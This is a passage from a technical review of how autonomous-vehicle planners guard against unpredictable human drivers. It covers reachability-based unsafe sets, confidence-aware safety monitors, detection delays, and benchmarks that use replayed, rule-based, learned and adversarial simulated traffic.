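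Such a confidence limit covers only the error from observing a limited number of drivers, not the effect of moving to another city, or of changes in the weather or in how people respond to the vehicle. If pedestrians learn that an automated vehicle always gives way, as Soni and Fox describe, last year's limit may be of little use for this year's pedestrians. Allowing for such changes takes judgement, and the choice between more delay and more crashes is arguably one for a regulator or operator as well as an engineer. Regulators and operators can discuss an error in percentage points more easily than a Kullback-Leibler radius or a penalty *m*, whose meaning depends on the unit of cost.

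If *ε* is too small, the true probability may lie outside the set and the planner takes the same risks as an overconfident one, while too large an *ε* makes it stop unnecessarily. In the crossing game, *ε* does not need to be precise, because the planner chooses Slow for any value between 1.2 and 43 points. Without Slow, the planner would switch from Go to Stop at about 8 points, and a slightly wrong *ε* could lead to either a serious crash risk or a vehicle that never moves. An ambiguity set is therefore most useful when the planner has a cautious action that still makes progress.

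The engineer has to state the period that *ε* covers, as with the probability itself. Suppose the opponent has a 1% chance of going at some point during a six-second crossing with 25 decisions, which is about 0.04% at each decision. Allowing for an error of 1 point over the whole crossing raises the chance that the planner prepares for to 2%, while allowing for the same error at every decision raises it to about 23%. Börve and colleagues' planner and He and Parker's program both assume the worst at each step separately, so an allowance that looks small at one step can make a long plan very cautious. However large *ε* is, it changes only the probabilities of the actions in the model, so it doesn't protect against a manoeuvre that the model leaves out.

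## Guarding against manoeuvres the driver model did not expect

A planner can prepare for an unlikely manoeuvre without assigning it a probability. It only needs limits on how hard the other car can brake, accelerate and steer, and it treats every manoeuvre within those limits as possible. Reachability analysis uses the limits to find the situations that could end in a crash whatever the ego vehicle does. A planner that avoids those situations does not need to estimate whether the other driver is pushy, distracted or drunk.

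### The states from which a crash cannot be avoided

The calculation treats the encounter as a chase in which the other car tries to cause a collision and the ego vehicle tries to prevent one. Let *x* describe the positions, headings and speeds of both cars, and let *ℓ*(*t*) be the gap between them at time *t*, which is zero or negative if they collide. The value of a situation is

*V*(*x*) = max over *u* of min over *w* of [min over *t* of *ℓ*(*t*)],

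where *u* stands for the ego vehicle's steering and braking and *w* for the opponent's. In words, *V* is the smallest gap that will occur over the next few seconds if the ego vehicle does its best to keep the cars apart and the opponent does its best to bring them together. Where *V* is zero or less, the opponent can force a crash. These states form the unsafe set.

For example, an ego vehicle that approaches a crossing at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If another car could reach the crossing at the same moment, every position less than 10 m from the crossing is in the unsafe set, unless the ego vehicle could swerve or get across first.

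*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) compares this method with a simpler one, forward reachability. Forward reachability computes everywhere the other car could be in the next few seconds and keeps the ego vehicle's plan out of that whole region, which soon covers most of the road. The first method's unsafe set is less restrictive because it allows for the ego vehicle's later reactions, such as swerving if the other car swerves.

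Computing the set is slow. Leung and colleagues needed about 70 hours for a model with seven variables, but they did this in advance, and their controller then looked up the values 100 times a second. Engineers usually place such a controller underneath an ordinary planner. The planner controls the car until it reaches the edge of the unsafe set, where the safety controller overrides the planner. This security strategy applies only at the last moment, so it does not make the car stop at every crossing.

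The guarantee holds only if the cars move as the model assumes. Leung and colleagues tested their controller on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with a virtual car, which a person steered with a joystick. In theory, *V* should never have fallen below zero, but in one case it dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, so a perfectly hostile driver could have made the cars overlap by 30 cm. The calculation assumed the car could turn its wheels instantly, but moving them from one extreme to the other took about two seconds. A safety buffer large enough to cover this delay would have prevented the car from swapping lanes at all.

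Wrong assumptions about the road have the same effect. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car travelling at 10 m/s can stop in about 6.4 m. At 0.4 it needs 12.7 m, so an unsafe set computed for the better surface would let the car get much too close. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network that takes the grip as an input, so it can supply the unsafe set for different surfaces. In every session on a test track, the network kept a full-size car between the track's edges while the car drove close to the limit of its tyres. However, the network only approximates the true set, and the tests involved no other traffic.

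Even with correct dynamics, the method is often too cautious for traffic. Two cars driving side by side are always close to the unsafe set, because either could swerve into the other. In Leung and colleagues' tests, a car that merely kept to one side of its own lane could make the ego vehicle swerve away. In a merge, the safety controller may stop the ego vehicle from entering a gap that another driver is opening for it.

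### Trusting the driver model only while it fits

A planner can reduce this caution by leaving out manoeuvres that a particular driver is very unlikely to make. Sankar and Han (2019), in *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed an early version, in which the planner guards against a range of errors in another car's predicted position and adjusts the range to its belief about how aggressive the driver is. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, applied a similar idea to the unsafe set. Their safety monitor works as follows:

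1. It solves two leader-follower games, one in which the human driver leads and one in which the driver follows. Both use the noisy-choice rule.
2. It compares the driver's recent movements with the predictions and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the driver's role and about the rule's parameter *β*, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. A low *β* means that the games explain the driver's behaviour poorly.
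3. It predicts the driver's possible trajectories, given the ego vehicle's plan, and discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining trajectories and treats these as the driver's limits.
5. It loads the unsafe set for those limits from a collection computed in advance. If the ego vehicle reaches the edge of this set, the safety controller takes over.

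If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, the belief shifts towards *β* = 0.1. All trajectories then become about equally likely, so the monitor stops discarding any and uses the full unsafe set again.

Because the threshold in the third step is low, the monitor needs strong evidence before it rules anything out. Suppose that a driver in the two-action crossing game has either *β* = 0.5, and practically never goes when the ego vehicle goes, or *β* = 0.01, and still goes 27% of the time. The monitor's belief in *β* = 0.01 must be below 0.37% (0.001 / 0.27) for it to rule out the driver going. If that belief is 0.2% and the driver then does something three times as likely with *β* = 0.01 as with *β* = 0.5, the belief rises to about 0.6%, and the monitor must again guard against the driver going.

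Tian and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation with three kinds of human driver. One played the game rationally, one played it with errors, and one was distracted and drove with constant controls whatever the ego vehicle did. They ran 20 interactions per test. The results for merging into a roundabout were as follows:

| Simulated driver | Overrides with the full unsafe set | Overrides with the adjusted set | Improvement in the ego vehicle's reward |
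|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Fits it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |

The paper defines the override figures as the average number of time steps per run that the safety controller was in charge, but it describes the first drop as "∼20%", which suggests that they may be percentages of the run. Either way, overrides fell by four-fifths with the driver who matched the model and hardly changed with the distracted one. The pattern was the same for lane changes on a motorway, where the figure fell from 28.3 to 9.2 with the first driver and from 64.8 to 62.3 with the second. There were no collisions with either version of the set, though 20 interactions are too few to establish that collisions are rare.

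Two further tests at the roundabout show why the monitor needs both the driver model and the confidence check. Without the check, the monitor kept relying on the model when the driver was distracted. The safety controller stepped in much less often (11.3), and the cars collided in 25% of interactions. With the check but a model in which drivers ignore the ego vehicle, there were no collisions, but the override figure for a cooperative driver was 24.7, about the same as with the full unsafe set. That model did not predict that the driver would make room, so the monitor's confidence in it fell and the monitor went back to using the full unsafe set.

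Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the ego vehicle. The adjusted set was smaller than the full one and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe, but the human drivers still entered it at times. They even entered sets based only on the controls that the other driver went on to use, so people accept smaller margins than any version of the method. Nearly all of these encounters presumably ended without a crash, so the replay is good evidence that the adjusted set causes fewer needless interventions, but it cannot show whether the monitor would intervene in time when needed.

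### Learning each driver's limits

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) takes the limits directly from the driver's movements, without modelling the driver's incentives. The planner starts with deliberately too narrow limits of 0.2 m/s² forwards or backwards and 0.1 m/s² sideways. Whenever the driver exceeds them, it widens them to include the new acceleration, and it never narrows them again. It then computes everywhere the driver's car could be over the next four seconds and makes two plans that share their first 0.4 seconds. One is efficient and relies on an ordinary forecast, while the other avoids the whole region the car could reach.

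They tested the planner on a recorded motorway manoeuvre in which a car moved over one lane, paused, and then abruptly continued into the ego vehicle's path. Over 33 runs with different starting distances, the results were:

| Planner | Collisions | Average speed | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a single forecast | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Learns the driver's limits | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 1.48 m |
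| Assumes wide limits (3 m/s²) from the start | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 6.53 m |

Learning the limits therefore prevented the collisions with very little loss of speed. However, all the runs used the same recorded manoeuvre, in which the other car moved sideways once before it cut in. This gave the planner some warning.

The guarantee covers only drivers who stay within the limits the planner has already learned. Formally, it requires the time between two updates to be longer than the four-second plan, so it does not cover a driver's first sharp swerve. Tian and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, returns to the full physical limits when a driver becomes hard to explain. Yang and colleagues' planner could also start with the physical limits, but its limits never narrow, so it would stay as cautious as the worst-case version.

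### Brief lapses and expected overrides

Another way to reduce caution is to limit how long the other driver behaves badly. *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) models other road users as distracted for the first few seconds and cooperative after that. During the distracted phase, their goal in the game is to get as close to the ego vehicle as possible, which is more dangerous than most real distraction. The planner solves for a Nash equilibrium over a 15-second horizon. In a simulated encounter with an oncoming car, the ego vehicle stayed close to its normal path when there was no distracted phase and swerved outwards when the phase lasted five seconds.

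This approach can handle several road users at once. Chiu and colleagues solved a game with two cars and a pedestrian in under 0.75 seconds, whereas the computation needed to find an unsafe set grows exponentially with the number of variables. However, the approach loses the safety guarantee, because a driver may stay distracted for longer than the planner assumes. The imagined driver also stops trying to cause a collision once one can no longer happen within the distracted phase. The plan can therefore include just a small swerve that delays the conflict, and rely on the other driver's cooperation to resolve the rest. Replanning helps, since every new plan begins with a new distracted phase. Chiu and colleagues show only planned trajectories, without collision rates, so it is unclear how much the method improves safety.

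*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) keeps the worst-case override but changes the planner. Overrides tend to be abrupt, and a planner that does not account for them triggers them more often than necessary. The *SHARP* planner predicts what the other driver might do, works out when the safety controller would step in, and penalises the plan for those interventions. For example, if the driver ahead may be about to change lanes, the ego vehicle waits until that driver has moved over before overtaking.

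The guarantee comes only from the override, which replaces any action that could take the car out of the safe states. A bad prediction can therefore make the journey slower or less comfortable, but not unsafe as long as the assumed dynamics hold. Hu and colleagues tested the method on motorway overtaking and at a crossing, using 50 recorded human trajectories for each. It performed at least 16% better than a planner that had the same predictions and override but did not anticipate being overridden. The method does not shrink the unsafe set, so the car cannot enter a gap that the set rules out, even if the other driver is making room. Its predictions also assume that the other driver does not react to the ego vehicle, and the computation grows quickly with the number of road users.

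*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) uses the unsafe set in both the planner and the override. The planner penalises trajectories that enter the set, and the override then makes the smallest change to the controls that keeps the car safe. In the simulations, the ego vehicle had to make a U-turn in front of two cars. Their drivers yielded, ignored the ego vehicle or accelerated to block it, but the planner always predicted that they would keep a constant speed. In 100 trials, DualShield completed every turn without a collision, in 4.7 seconds on average. A similar planner with only a penalty for being close to other cars took 4.3 seconds but collided in 10% of trials. A third planner, which used the same unsafe set with a different search method, had no collisions but completed only 80% of the turns, in 7.4 seconds on average.

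These results show that a worst-case method does not have to be slow, even with a poor forecast. But the set was small partly because the method assumed that the other cars could turn by at most 10 degrees per second and the ego vehicle by 60, and because the calculation covered only the next second. Even the hostile drivers stayed within the turning limits, so the trials did not test a manoeuvre that the model left out. DualShield also needed 0.78 seconds for each planning step, while the simulation required a new decision every 0.1 seconds.

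### When the warning comes too late

The main objection to a monitor that relies on a driver model is that it may detect a bad model too late. Returning to the full unsafe set protects the ego vehicle only if it is still outside that set. But the adjusted set saves time by letting the ego vehicle enter states that the full set forbids. If the other driver does something unexpected while the ego vehicle is in one of those states, a crash may already be unavoidable.

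A stopping-distance calculation shows how much the delay matters. A car that travels at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to detect the problem and then brakes at a rate *a* needs

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. Suppose that the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and is 12 m from the crossing when the other driver, who had seemed to be yielding, starts to go:

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the crossing |
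|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | Stops in time |
| 0.3 s | 13 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 5.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 1.4 s | 24 m | 10 m/s |

The ego vehicle can afford a delay of only 0.2 seconds. After one second, braking hardly reduces its speed before it reaches the crossing.

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives examples of realistic detection delays. It uses CUSUM, a standard statistical method that adds up the evidence that a forecast's errors have become abnormal and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In one scene, the alarm came 14 samples after the change. Across three versions of the method, the worst-case average delays were three, five and eight samples. If a car checked its forecasts ten times a second, delays of three and 14 samples would be the 0.3 and 1.4 seconds in the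 table.

These methods work best when the engineer knows what the errors will look like after the forecast fails, which is hardly possible for an unexpected manoeuvre. For this case, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has the engineer choose the smallest increase in error that the method should detect.

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In the earlier example, a courteous driver fails to brake in any given second with probability 0.3. If the monitor raises an alarm after one second without braking, it will falsely flag 30% of courteous drivers. Waiting two seconds reduces this to 9%, and waiting three reduces it to 2.7%, if whether the driver brakes in one second is independent of the others. At 10 m/s, a car travels another 10 m during each extra second.

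Most of the experiments don't test late changes in behaviour. Tian and colleagues' distracted driver ignored the ego vehicle from the start, so the monitor's confidence had time to fall before the cars were close. Wang and colleagues' planner narrows its safety margin as its uncertainty about a driver falls, and it treats the driver's character as fixed throughout the encounter. The margin would therefore be narrow when a driver who had seemed predictable did something new.

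Yang and colleagues come closest to testing such a change. In one of their simulations, the ego vehicle approached a crossing at 10 m/s, and an oncoming car that had been driving normally turned abruptly across its path. Their planner slowed down, moved aside and kept at least 0.55 m from the other cars, while two planners that relied on a single forecast collided. This result is encouraging but covers only one scenario.

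An engineer can also allow for the delay by letting the monitor use the adjusted set only while the ego vehicle could still stop after a late warning. At 10 m/s and with a delay of one second, the monitor could use the driver model only when the ego vehicle is more than 20 m from the crossing, which gives up most of the benefit. At 5 m/s the distance is 7.5 m, so the monitor can use the model for much longer if the ego vehicle approaches slowly.

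## How robustness to unpredictable drivers is tested

A planner that relies on its driver model only at low speed takes longer in exchange for safety, so a test has to measure both travel time and safety. Most tests start with the collision rate, which is the share of encounters that end in a crash or the number of crashes per kilometre. This measure alone favours a car that never moves. In the crossing game, a planner that always chooses Stop has a collision rate of zero against every opponent, but if the opponent keeps yielding too, it never gets across.

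The success rate is the share of runs in which the car reaches its goal without a crash, usually within a time limit. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser version, in which a run fails if the car has a severe collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or makes extremely little progress.

Delay is the extra time an encounter takes compared with an empty road. If testers average it over completed runs only, a planner that gets stuck can look fast. Suppose one planner finishes eight runs out of ten in 6 seconds each and never finishes the other two. A second planner also takes 6 seconds on each of those eight runs, but finishes the two harder ones in 20 seconds each. The first planner averages 6 seconds and the second 8.8, although the second is better because it finishes every run.

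Because crashes are rare, testers also measure near misses. One measure is time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, 12 m behind a car doing 6 m/s, the gap closes at 4 m/s and the time to collision is 3 seconds. At a crossing, testers often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one car leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. If the opponent leaves that area after 4.0 seconds and the ego vehicle enters it after 4.8, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

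Time to collision assumes constant speed and direction, so it gives no warning of an unpredictable driver's manoeuvre until the manoeuvre has begun. Post-encroachment time can be the same whether the planner controlled a close pass with such a driver or escaped by luck.

A tester who knows the opponent's true policy can also calculate how much the planner loses by not knowing it:

loss = *U*(best response to the true policy) − *U*(the planner's choice).

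In game theory, regret is how much a player loses by not choosing the best response to an opponent's policy. Against an opponent that goes 10% of the time, Slow loses nothing, Stop loses 6.2 points and Go loses 7.2. Regret puts crashes and delay on one scale, so neither a reckless car nor a stationary one scores well. But it depends on the payoffs, and calculating it requires the other driver's true policy, which testers rarely know outside a simulation.

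### Assumed drivers against actual drivers

A planner chooses the best action against the driver it assumes. If the simulated driver follows the same model, the test can reveal programming errors, slow computation or a poor search for the best plan, but not whether the model is right. To find that out, a tester can build a grid with a row for each driver the planner might assume and a column for each driver it might actually meet. For the crossing game, the losses are:

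| Planner assumes that the driver goes | Driver goes 2% of the time | Driver goes 10% of the time | Driver goes 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time (chooses Go) | 0 | 7.2 | 45 |
| 10% of the time (chooses Slow) | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% of the time (chooses Stop) | 7.8 | 6.2 | 0 |

All three planners look perfect on the diagonal of the grid, where their assumptions are correct. Elsewhere, the planner that assumes 10% loses at most 1 point, while the one that assumes 2% can lose 45.

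The grid should also include drivers who don't follow the noisy-choice rule, such as the distracted driver described earlier, who goes 20% of the time regardless. A planner that assumes the rule with *β* = 0.05 loses 16.4 points with this driver. A planner that assumes a fixed 10% chance that the driver goes loses nothing with the distracted driver and about 1.3 points with one who follows the rule.

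Much of the evidence for planners that learn a driver's type comes from the diagonal, although Tian and colleagues' distracted driver was an exception.

Researchers who train planners by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars, use the term cross-play for tests that pair a policy with others it didn't train with. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports a grid of results for policies from five separate training runs, with each policy driving among copies of itself and among policies from the other runs. The runs differ only in their random seed, so their policies probably differ from each other much less than they differ from a human driver.

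### Replayed traffic

The simplest way to put human behaviour into a test is to replay it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. In its non-reactive mode, every other road user repeats its recorded movements while the planner controls the ego vehicle. The behaviour is real, including any odd manoeuvres in the recording, but the other road users do not respond to the ego vehicle.

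In replayed traffic, if the planner slows down where the recorded driver did not, the car behind may hit it. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned recorded drives into three-dimensional scenes and had four planners drive through them using simulated cameras. With replayed traffic, 39% to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car hit the planner's car from behind.

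When the other cars could brake for something blocking their path, collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault fell from 195 to 9 over 656 episodes. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but the increase is not statistically significant. These results are strong evidence that replay inflates the total number of crashes, but only weak evidence for the paper's further claim that replay undercounts the crashes a planner causes.

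Test results also depend on how fault is assigned. Li and colleagues treat the ego vehicle as at fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Under this rule, a planner that brakes hard for no reason would not be at fault if a faster car then hit it from behind. Counting every collision against the planner would fix this, but would also penalise it for collisions with cars that could not brake.

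Replay can also favour planners that imitate the recorded driver, since the traffic fits around that driver's path. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation scored between 85 and 90 out of 100 in nuPlan's replayed traffic but had difficulty adapting when the other cars reacted. The paper's planner, which learned by trial and error, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic.

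### Rule-based traffic that reacts

In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard rule for following the vehicle ahead. It sets a car's acceleration to

d*v*/d*t* = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s**/*s*)²],

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its preferred speed, *s* the gap ahead, *s** the gap it wants, *a* its maximum acceleration and *δ* usually 4. On an empty road, the car speeds up until it reaches *v*₀. If the gap shrinks to half of *s**, the last term equals 4, and the car brakes at three to four times *a*.

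This removes most of the artificial rear-end crashes, but the cars are more predictable than people. The rule is deterministic, so a car always reacts to the same situation in the same way. It also follows the centre of its lane and never swerves or moves sideways to make room. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that such rules reproduce traffic as a whole but have difficulty capturing the variety among individual drivers. At junctions, the cars can also be less cooperative than people. Peng and colleagues show one that goes first as if the ego vehicle were not there.

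Pedestrians and cyclists in nuPlan still repeat their recorded movements, because its developers considered their behaviour too uncooperative to model easily. Li and colleagues instead give pedestrians a randomised policy. The probability that a pedestrian at the kerb steps into the road within a time Δ*t* is

1 − exp(−*λ*Δ*t*),

where *λ* depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited, and a few other conditions. This form avoids the time-step problem described earlier. If *λ* stays at 0.105 per second, the pedestrian has a 10% chance of entering within a second, whether the simulation draws once or ten times. Li and colleagues fitted most of the rule to recorded road entries. The recordings contained few yielding vehicles, so they had to set that part by assumption, although it determines how much influence the ego vehicle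 has.

An engineer can also script one odd manoeuvre in otherwise orderly traffic. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compares eight planners in CARLA, a driving simulator. All eight scored 100 when they turned right at a junction without signals. When an opposing car ran a red light, their scores ranged from 58.2 to 88.6. A scripted test is easy to repeat and covers behaviour that recordings may lack, but a planner can be tuned to the script without getting better at handling other surprises.

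### Learned traffic that reacts

Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that gradually turns random noise into trajectories. The model updates the trajectories ten times a second as the ego vehicle moves. To save computation, it controls only the cars that an algorithm selects as most relevant to the ego vehicle, based on distance, relative speed and direction. The remaining cars repeat their recorded movements.

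The change of traffic reversed the ranking of some planners. These are the results on nuPlan's harder scenarios, with scores out of 100:

| Planner | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic | Success rate in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 | 80.88% |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 | 79.41% |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 | 84.19% |
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 | 91.54% |

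PDM-Closed uses the IDM rule to generate its own plans, so its lead in IDM traffic may partly reflect its similarity to the cars around it. PlanTF, which learned by imitating human drivers, trails PDM-Closed by 15 points in IDM traffic and leads it by 6 in learned traffic, yet PDM-Closed still has a slightly higher success rate. The ranking therefore depends on both the traffic and the measure used.

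Peng and colleagues conclude that the learned traffic gives a fairer test. The last row of the table supports this, since a recorded human drive that presumably went well on the road scores only 68.80 among IDM cars. But this comparison also favours any traffic that stays close to the recording, as most cars in the new benchmark do. PlanTF, Diffusion-Planner and the simulated cars all learned to reproduce human driving, so the learned traffic may bring back the diagonal problem in another form by favouring planners that expect typical human behaviour.

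The traffic resembled the recordings more closely. With the learned cars, the ego vehicle collided in 1.45% of cases, compared with 1.53% for replay and 2.33% for IDM cars, and the times to collision were also closer to the recorded ones. However, a model could match these averages well and still never produce rare behaviour, such as a driver who brakes on approach and then goes anyway.

### Searching for dangerous behaviour

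A tester can search for a rare manoeuvre instead of waiting for it to occur. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a learned simulator that accepts a destination for each driver. The other driver heads for that destination and reacts to the ego vehicle on the way. The tester fixes the map, the starting positions and the ego vehicle's goal, and varies only the other driver's destination.

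A search algorithm tries a destination, records the smallest distance between the cars, and fits a statistical model that predicts this distance for destinations it has not tried. It then picks a destination where the model predicts a close encounter or is very unsure, and repeats the process. Mondelli and colleagues ran 75 tests this way for each of three starting positions, and another 75 with destinations spread evenly over the road ahead:

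| Other car starts | Collisions, spread-out destinations | Collisions, searched destinations | Time to collision, spread-out | Time to collision, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% | 0.84 s | 0.53 s |
| In front, to the right | 12% | 35% | 1.34 s | 0.66 s |
| Behind | 3% | 21% | 1.39 s | 0.63 s |

The planner under test predicted that other cars would keep their lane and speed, and the search found situations where this prediction was wrong. When the other car started ahead, it braked as the ego vehicle changed lanes. When it started behind, it overtook and moved into the same lane. With the other car in front, the spread-out tests found no crash, although their average time to collision of 0.84 seconds suggested that a crash was close.

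The search is most useful for finding faults that an engineer can correct. The 16%, 35% and 21% do not estimate how often the planner would crash on a road, since even the spread-out destinations do not follow the proportions in real traffic. These figures also depend on the search algorithm, and a better one would make the same planner look worse.

The method assumes that drivers are unpredictable because their destinations are unknown. Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover people who are drunk, distracted or panicking, and that a simulator trained on recordings is poor at producing behaviour that the recordings lack.

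Adversarial training goes further by training the simulated traffic to make the planner fail, then training the planner to withstand it. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes an early version without other cars, in which the adversary disturbed the ego vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. When the adversary was rewarded only for making the controller fail, it nearly always used the full disturbance. The controller then became overcautious, failed to recover from early mistakes, or learned to handle only that one disturbance. Rewarding the adversary for keeping its disturbances small reduced these problems.

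*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) retrains a model that predicts how road users move so that it can also control an attacker. In each scene, the model selects one car to attack the planner and adds a second only if the pair is likely to do more harm than one car alone.

Training two attackers requires measuring how much each contributes. Suppose the planner scores 8 in normal traffic, 5 when only car A attacks, 7 when only car B attacks, and 1 when both do. With both attacking, removing A would raise the score from 1 to 7, so A's contribution is 6. Removing B instead would raise it from 1 to 5, so B's contribution is 4. B lowers the score by only 1 on its own but does more damage alongside A, for example by blocking the ego vehicle's escape route. The method rewards each attacker for a mixture of its own contribution and the pair's total effect, which here is the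 7-point drop from 8 to 1.

The attackers then stop learning, and the planner trains against them. Training compares the planner's score with the original planner's score under the same attack, and gives extra weight to the attacks where the planner does worst by comparison. A further constraint keeps the planner's behaviour close to the original's so that it does not become too cautious in normal traffic. Nie and colleagues report competitive results on nuPlan and on interPlan, a test set that contains 335 specially altered scenarios according to *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025).

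The attackers trained only against the original planner, so they may miss new weaknesses in the retrained one. They also build their attacks from the same small movements as normal traffic, which keeps the attacks plausible but rules out some extreme manoeuvres. Most importantly, a distracted driver does not aim for the ego vehicle, so a planner that has learned to evade deliberate attacks could still be unprepared for a driver who fails to brake.

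### People driving in the simulator

A human participant can do things that no traffic model contains. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) describes a simulator in which a person drives among automated cars, using either a steering wheel and pedals or a keyboard. The simulation updates the cars 100 times a second, and the planner runs separately so that a slow calculation does not freeze the picture.

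Timing matters in such a test because a driver who sees the ego vehicle late also reacts late. Without special synchronisation, the simulation drifted from real time by up to two seconds. This is longer than the 1.3-second reaction delay that Khakpour and colleagues inferred for ordinary drivers. Bi and Wang's method kept the drift below about 0.2 seconds.

In one test of two planners, a person used a keyboard to control another car, changing lanes suddenly, stopping in front of the ego vehicle and blocking its path. The planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) braked and stopped behind the other car. The planner that predicted constant speed and direction changed lanes instead, which brought the cars closer together.

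These are demonstrations rather than measurements of robustness, since the paper reports no crash rates and no tests on a sample of participants. Even in a larger study, participants may drive more boldly than they would on a road because nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and someone trying to provoke the planner is not distracted. The simulator can save each encounter as a new test case, but the human driver's movements are then fixed, so the test has the same weakness as replayed traffic.

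### What 17.5 years between incidents rests on

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train one neural network on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. The network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian, but each has its own randomly chosen priorities. Some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network can't see the other road users' priorities or destinations when it controls each one, so it has to learn to drive without them.

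The training also includes driving errors. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The affected drivers get no advance signal of this, so their behaviour gives the others no warning.

The policy trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drove in simulation for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For this test, they gave every road user priorities that put safety first, reduced the random disturbances to their movements, and let them make decisions more often. The result belongs on the diagonal of the grid of assumed and actual drivers because every road user ran the same policy, though these drivers were unusually careful. It shows that the policy can drive among copies of itself for a very long time between incidents, but not how often it would crash among people.

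For comparison, the paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and up to one per 24,800 km in a narrower setting such as San Francisco, a rate 33 times as high. Neither figure is directly comparable with the simulation, because human drivers face drunk and distracted people, bad weather and things they cannot see.

The same policy also drove in traffic it had not trained with. In nuPlan's reactive mode, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to replayed pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other road users who ran red lights. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attribute 55.6% of these to the simulated traffic and 41.7% to scenarios that began with a collision.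 The remaining five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

These results are impressive, because the policy never saw human driving in training and still outperformed planners designed for each benchmark. But they fall far short of the 17.5-year figure. The scenarios last at most 14 seconds, so all 44,097 in Waymax add up to no more than 172 hours of driving. Counting only the five avoidable collisions, that is at least one about every 34 hours. The scenarios include many turns and merges and are probably harder than average driving, and faulty data contributed to some of the five collisions. Even so, such a large gap shows how much the 17.5-year figure depends on the other drivers.

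Sorting collisions by fault also measures something other than robustness. The two drivers who ran red lights in nuPlan were to blame for those crashes, but a planner that is robust to unpredictable drivers should still avoid as many such crashes as physically possible.

### How many runs, and with which drivers

Even a realistic test says little if it is short. If a planner has no crashes in *n* independent runs, the highest crash rate *p* that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

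(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Each of Tian and colleagues' tests had 20 runs, for which *p* is 14%. A planner that crashes in one encounter out of seven would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. To show that the crash rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a crash, or about 4,700 runs if one ends in a crash. If a person drives the other car and each encounter takes one minute, 3,000 runs take 50 hours.

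The formula assumes that the runs are independent samples of the encounters the tester cares about. Repeating one recorded cut-in from 3,000 slightly different starting positions would reveal little about how the planner handles other drivers.

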